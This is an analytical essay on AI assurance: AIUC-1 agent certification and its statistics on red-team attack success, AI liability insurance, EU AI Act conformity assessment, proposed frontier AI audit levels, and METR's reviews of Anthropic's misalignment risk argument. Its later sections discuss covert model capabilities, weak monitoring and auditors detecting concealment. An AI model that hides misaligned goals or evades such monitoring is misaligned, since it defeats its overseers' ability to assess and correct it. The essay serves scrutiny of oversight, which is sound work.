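The security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The vendor also picks the auditor, so auditors have the same reason to be lenient as they do in SOC 2. Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC profits at several points in the process, including from the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser also compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 crisis.

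In July 2026, AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that an agent be defined as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. The requirements and controls it released that month still contain no definition. Even a good definition would not stop a vendor from certifying its safest agent and displaying the badge beside all its others. Buyers are better protected if they follow Zeltser's advice to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

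In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest, warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence", and says that assessors' conflicts should be transparent. This is unusually frank for a company selling certificates, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. AIUC's founders make a more substantial argument that bad certificates would cost the company money through its insurance business.

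### What 5,000 tests can show

If attacks are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 5,000 attacks the bound is about 0.06%, which still allows about 600 successes in a million attacks.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on success rate | Possible successes per million |
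|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 417 | 0.72% | 7,200 |

The last row is there because ElevenLabs spread its 5,835 tests over 14 risk categories, an average of 417 each. For a buyer who worries mainly about leaked data, the relevant figure is the number of tests for leaks rather than the total. The table also assumes no failures. Limebear gives the number of tests but not how many failed. Five failures in 5,000 would raise the bound to about 0.21%, or 2,100 per million.

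It is also doubtful that the 5,000 tests were independent. If they consisted of 100 attack methods, each reworded 50 times, and the rewording did not affect the results, the tester would in effect have run 100 trials. The bound would then be about 3%, or 30,000 successes per million attempts.

As with a laboratory's tests, the bound does not cover new kinds of attack. AIUC sensibly models its scenarios on real incidents, so they resemble past attacks. An attacker who finds a new method that works can use it repeatedly, and may succeed close to 100% of the time.

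### Armilla's warranty and insurance

Armilla started by assessing AI models for qualities such as accuracy, bias and robustness. In 2023 it added a warranty for products that passed, backed by the insurers Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. According to TechCrunch's *Armilla wants to give companies a warranty for AI*, the warranty reimbursed the buyer's licence fee if the product failed to perform as its seller had promised. That fee may be far smaller than the harm, for example if a €50,000 screening tool wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants and the buyer faces lawsuits.

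In 2025 Armilla began to sell liability insurance that pays damages and legal fees if a customer or other third party sues over harm from an underperforming AI tool (*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, Financial Times, 2025). Several insurers at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer, carry the risk, and Armilla assesses the tool and arranges the cover.

The policy pays only if the tool performed below the level the insurer expected at the start, so a mistake alone is not enough. In the Financial Times's example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. At 1,000 answers a day, wrong answers would rise from 50 to 150. If accuracy stays at 95%, the policy may pay nothing for harm caused by the usual 50 wrong answers.

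This trigger gives Armilla a strong reason to measure the starting level accurately, but much less reason to demand a high one. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time when the policy began, and still is, has not deteriorated. As with a SOC 2 report, the outside party's approval means little to a buyer who doesn't know what the vendor promised.

### Does the insurer's money make the certificate reliable?

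AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues in VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents* that "insurers have an incentive to tell the truth". If an insurer exaggerates the risks, it loses customers to a cheaper rival, and if it understates them, it goes bankrupt paying claims. It therefore wants accurate tests, which is why a buyer can trust its certificate.

VentureBeat supports this with the history of car safety, where US insurers set up an institute that crash-tests cars. The institute has pushed manufacturers to build safer cars, but its ratings, which began in 1995, followed government action. The US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968 and published crash ratings from 1979. Insurers also had huge numbers of similar accidents to learn from.

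The argument's opening premise, that the insurer pays for failures, is only partly true of AIUC. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, with backing from traditional insurers. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* also says that "leading insurers" offer it. If those insurers pay the claims, AIUC loses future business and perhaps some commission when a certificate is bad, but it does not pay the claim. The founders' reply to Zeltser would be much stronger if AIUC published what share of each loss it bears.

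Insurers have an incentive to prevent frequent, moderate losses but almost none to prevent the catastrophes that worry people most about AI, because they pay only up to the policy limit. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a €500 million disaster, and the limit is €1 million. The expected annual harm is €500,000, but the insurer's expected cost is only €1,000. A €50,000 test that removed this risk would be a bargain for society, but it would be irrational for the insurer to pay for it.

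Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurance also did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, even though that was a familiar kind of loss. Insurers depend on claims arriving separately, but a flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of agents to fail in the same week.

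Exclusions narrow the incentive further, because an insurer has no financial reason to test for harm it won't pay for. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. This creates demand for specialist cover from companies such as AIUC and Armilla, but it also suggests that many ordinary insurers would rather avoid the risk than learn to measure it.

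Even if an insurer wants accurate tests, the certificate may not be informative. The insurer can charge a risky vendor three times as much as a safe one, and both will show buyers the same badge. A buyer would learn far more from the premium, limit and exclusions. A safe vendor should be willing to disclose them, and a buyer with enough bargaining power should ask for them.

### The record of cyber insurance

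People once made the same argument for cyber insurance, and the early results were disappointing. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined policies and pricing documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others relied mostly on the customer's size or industry, and only some adjusted the price for the customer's security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped.

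Competition was part of the reason. Kvist is right that an insurer who underestimates risk eventually pays for it, but until then it can win customers with low prices and easy questionnaires. Heavy ransomware losses around 2020 led insurers to raise premiums and insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This is decent evidence that insurers can raise standards once claims become expensive enough.

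Insurers can also learn which standards matter. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims. Tightening system settings was much more strongly associated with fewer incidents than several better-known measures were. This is a correlation, reported by a company that sells insurance, but finding it required claims data, which a checklist alone doesn't provide.

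AI insurers will need years of claims to do the same, and their data will go out of date faster. A claim from 2026 may concern a model that the vendor replaced before the lawsuit began. For now, an AIUC-1 or Armilla certificate is about as reliable as the tests behind it, and the insurance adds only modest assurance.

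## Conformity under the EU AI Act and audits of frontier developers

Buying an AIUC-1 certificate or an Armilla policy is voluntary. But the 2024 EU AI Act will oblige providers of "high-risk" AI systems to show that each system meets a set of legal requirements before they sell it. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and in most cases the provider carries it out alone.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

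The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. A system is also high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. A provider can sometimes exempt an Annex III system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming files. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to the dates below.

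| Type of system | Who assesses it? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, such as those for hiring, credit and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment | Usually the notified body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

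A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out conformity assessments. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public regulator carries out the assessment instead.

The invented company's customer-service assistant is not on the list, so it needs no conformity assessment. If the company adapts the same model to rank job applicants, it must run a quality management system and write technical documentation that covers the design, the training data, the test results and how people can oversee the system. Under the internal control procedure, its own staff check all this against the Act. The company signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years in case a regulator asks for them, but nobody outside the company has to read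 them before the first sale.

A CE marking on a hiring tool therefore lacks the independent auditor's signature that a SOC 2 report has. But the law sets the requirements, whereas a SOC 2 auditor judges a company against its own promises. A provider that breaks its duties also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

Notified bodies review systems much more thoroughly. They examine the quality management system and the documentation, get access to the training and test data, and can run their own tests. If that isn't enough, they can demand access to the model. Their certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for systems covered by EU product legislation.

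Changes to a model cause fewer problems under the EU AI Act than under Common Criteria. A provider must repeat the assessment only after a "substantial modification", a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A company that updates its model every three days therefore has an incentive to describe its planned changes broadly.

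### Standards, certificates and presumptions

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. This presumption is valuable to providers because the Act's requirements can be imprecise. For example, the Act demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number.

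The standards are late. The Commission first asked for them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. The delay was a main reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Following a draft standard, however closely, gives a vendor no presumption of conformity. Until the final standards or the Commission's substitute are available, every provider of a biometric system needs an assessment by a notified body.

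Article 42 adds a separate presumption of conformity for cybersecurity. AI systems certified under a scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act are presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the certificate covers them, provided the scheme's reference is in the Official Journal. EUCC, the European version of Common Criteria, is based on the Cybersecurity Act, so an EUCC certificate could in principle qualify. EUCC's rules were published in the Official Journal in 2024, but it is unclear whether that is enough or whether the Commission must list the scheme specifically for the AI Act.

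Coverage is the bigger obstacle. The AI Act requires defences against poisoned training data and against inputs crafted to make a model fail, where those attacks are relevant. A Security Target that lists only access control and encryption would support a presumption of conformity with little of this. A certificate that treats the language model as untrusted and covers only the software around it has the same weakness. Even with a perfect EUCC certificate, the provider would have to show separately that the system is accurate and that people can oversee it.

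SOC 2 reports, AIUC-1 certificates and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates give no presumption of conformity with the Act, but they can supply evidence. A SOC 2 report can show that staff approved changes and restricted access. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate shows that the organisation has procedures for managing AI risks, but the auditors do not determine whether a particular hiring tool meets the Act. AIUC-1 comes closest to the Act's subject because its testers attack a specific agent, and a provider could include the results in the technical documentation. However, AIUC-1 makes human review of high-risk outputs optional, while the Act requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system.

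### "AI Act compliant"

The EU AI Act has no procedure for confirming a vendor's claim to be "AI Act compliant", because conformity assessment applies to systems rather than companies. The provider's declaration covers one named high-risk system, and only a notified body can issue a certificate under the Act. An accountant could give an opinion on management's claim of compliance, but it would have no special legal status.

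Some claims of compliance will be true but almost uninformative. The customer-service assistant mainly has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, so its maker could truthfully advertise compliance after adding one sentence to the chat window. A claim made in 2026 that the hiring tool complies is a forecast, because the duties don't apply for another year. Buyers can learn more by asking which system the claim covers, which articles it covers, and who did the assessment, none of which they can learn from a table that maps a private standard to articles of the Act.

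Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models. They do not need an outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. These models will get more outside scrutiny than most hiring tools, but the evaluators examine the model and may learn little about the company that built it.

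### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of entire developers. It defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

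The argument for auditing the whole company is that an accurate audit of one product can still give a wrong picture of its developer. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Thieves may also be able to reach the weights of a secure public service through the training servers, then run the stolen model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was an early attempt to look inside companies. It assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which an audit of their products would miss.

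The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost estimates come with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy |
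| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff interviews; the system with its safeguards removed | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; decisions as managers make them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large secret training runs |
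| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That no unknown flaw exists in well-studied cryptography, and no wholly new method of evasion | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

A reader of an AAL-1 report can conclude very little about the company. The paper's sample finding for that level is that a three-week test found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. AAL-2 is also the first level at which the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence.

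A higher AAL, like a higher EAL in Common Criteria, means only that the examination was deeper. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Common Criteria evaluators focus on outside attackers, while auditors at higher AALs increasingly guard against the developer itself. At AAL-4, they assume that the developer may be hiding models from them, so the paper draws on arms control.

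EALs are also specified in far more detail than AALs, which are still only a few pages of description. Two auditors could do quite different work and both call it AAL-2. The paper calls for standard methods, without which an AAL could become another badge that doesn't show how thorough the audit was.

Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, though audits at both levels would assume that the company is not lying.

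### Expiry dates, overseers and payment

The paper proposes several defences against checkbox auditing, many of them from other industries. AI auditors could use "clean rooms", as in company mergers, where outsiders can study secrets without taking them away. Regulators test car emissions in their own facilities so that manufacturers can't prepare for the exact test. Like financial auditors, AI auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a client withholds records without good reason.

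Each finding would also state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and monitor live systems automatically. This suits frequent updates much better than a fixed-term certificate, but it works only if someone notices when an assumption stops being true. After a three-week AAL-1 audit, the auditor is no longer there to notice, so the company would have to report the change that cancels its own favourable finding.

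The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to inspect firms that audit listed companies. It could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The company could still pay at AAL-1 and AAL-2, so the conflict of interest would remain at the only levels that are practical soon.

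Two of the paper's 48 authors work for AIUC, and three work for METR. The paper recommends that governments require frontier developers to hold explicit AI insurance when they bid for public contracts, which would suit AIUC's business. METR would be an obvious candidate to do the audits. The paper discloses these affiliations and states that most authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The insurance recommendation deserves more suspicion than the assurance levels, because the levels also show how little a cheap audit can prove.

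In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) worry more about the rules that auditors follow. They argue that fixed AI standards go out of date before they do much good. A standard written for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been useless by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had replaced the model and added images. Early in 2023, the program AutoGPT turned text models into agents that carried out multi-step plans, a risk that earlier audits had not tested for. Published tests can also leak into training data, after which a good score means little.

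The proposed remedy is a permanent board that would keep revising how auditors work. The board would have auditors examine how a company builds its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as US aviation regulators do when they ask airline employees about safety culture. It would be independent of industry, because standards that companies write for themselves lack credibility.

The diagnosis is convincing, but a board might not move faster than the committees that were late with the EU's standards. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies can capture such bodies. Their best precedents, in aviation, nuclear power and medicines, also rest on regulators who can ground aircraft or close plants. An AI board without legal power would depend on developers agreeing to follow it.

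### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. The argument is a chain of eight graded claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Others concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent the worst harm.

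In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

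Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

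METR accepted the main claim but rejected much of the support for it, and a certificate could not have expressed that combination. A pass would have indicated that the risk was low and hidden the reviewers' doubts about the evidence, while a fail would have suggested that the models were dangerous, which METR did not believe. Even a qualified opinion of the SOC 2 kind would not have fit well.

Readers can also use the reasoning to judge when to stop relying on the conclusion. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the reasoning no longer supports the finding once Anthropic has a much stronger model, even if none of its safeguards has changed. Anthropic's report lists a sudden jump in capabilities among its limitations, and a twelve-month certificate would have stayed valid through such a jump.

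A simple verdict requires an agreed measure of risk and an agreed limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that neither exists. Companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider can cleanly verify, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. A bank deciding whether to buy a model can't do much with a graded written judgement such as "best guess", but a pass mark at this stage would make the auditor's personal judgement look like a measurement.

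The review does not fit neatly on the AAL scale either. The reviewers saw an internal safety argument, which is AAL-2 material, but did not run their own tests, as an AAL-1 auditor would. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, is closer to AAL-1. METR (2026) reported in September that Anthropic provided ten business days of remote access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's text before METR approved the final version.

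Deeper access creates a new problem for readers, who have to trust the reviewer's judgement on evidence they can't see, much as they trust an accountant's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the risk of AI dangerously speeding up AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered.

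Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them; similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

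These are serious objections, and the AAL-2 rules on cooling-off periods and disclosure would answer only some of them. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR has published unwelcome findings more than once. In May, for example, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But readers would not necessarily learn of a review that a company had vetoed. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without a fee, but that does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the developer still controls access for the next evaluation.
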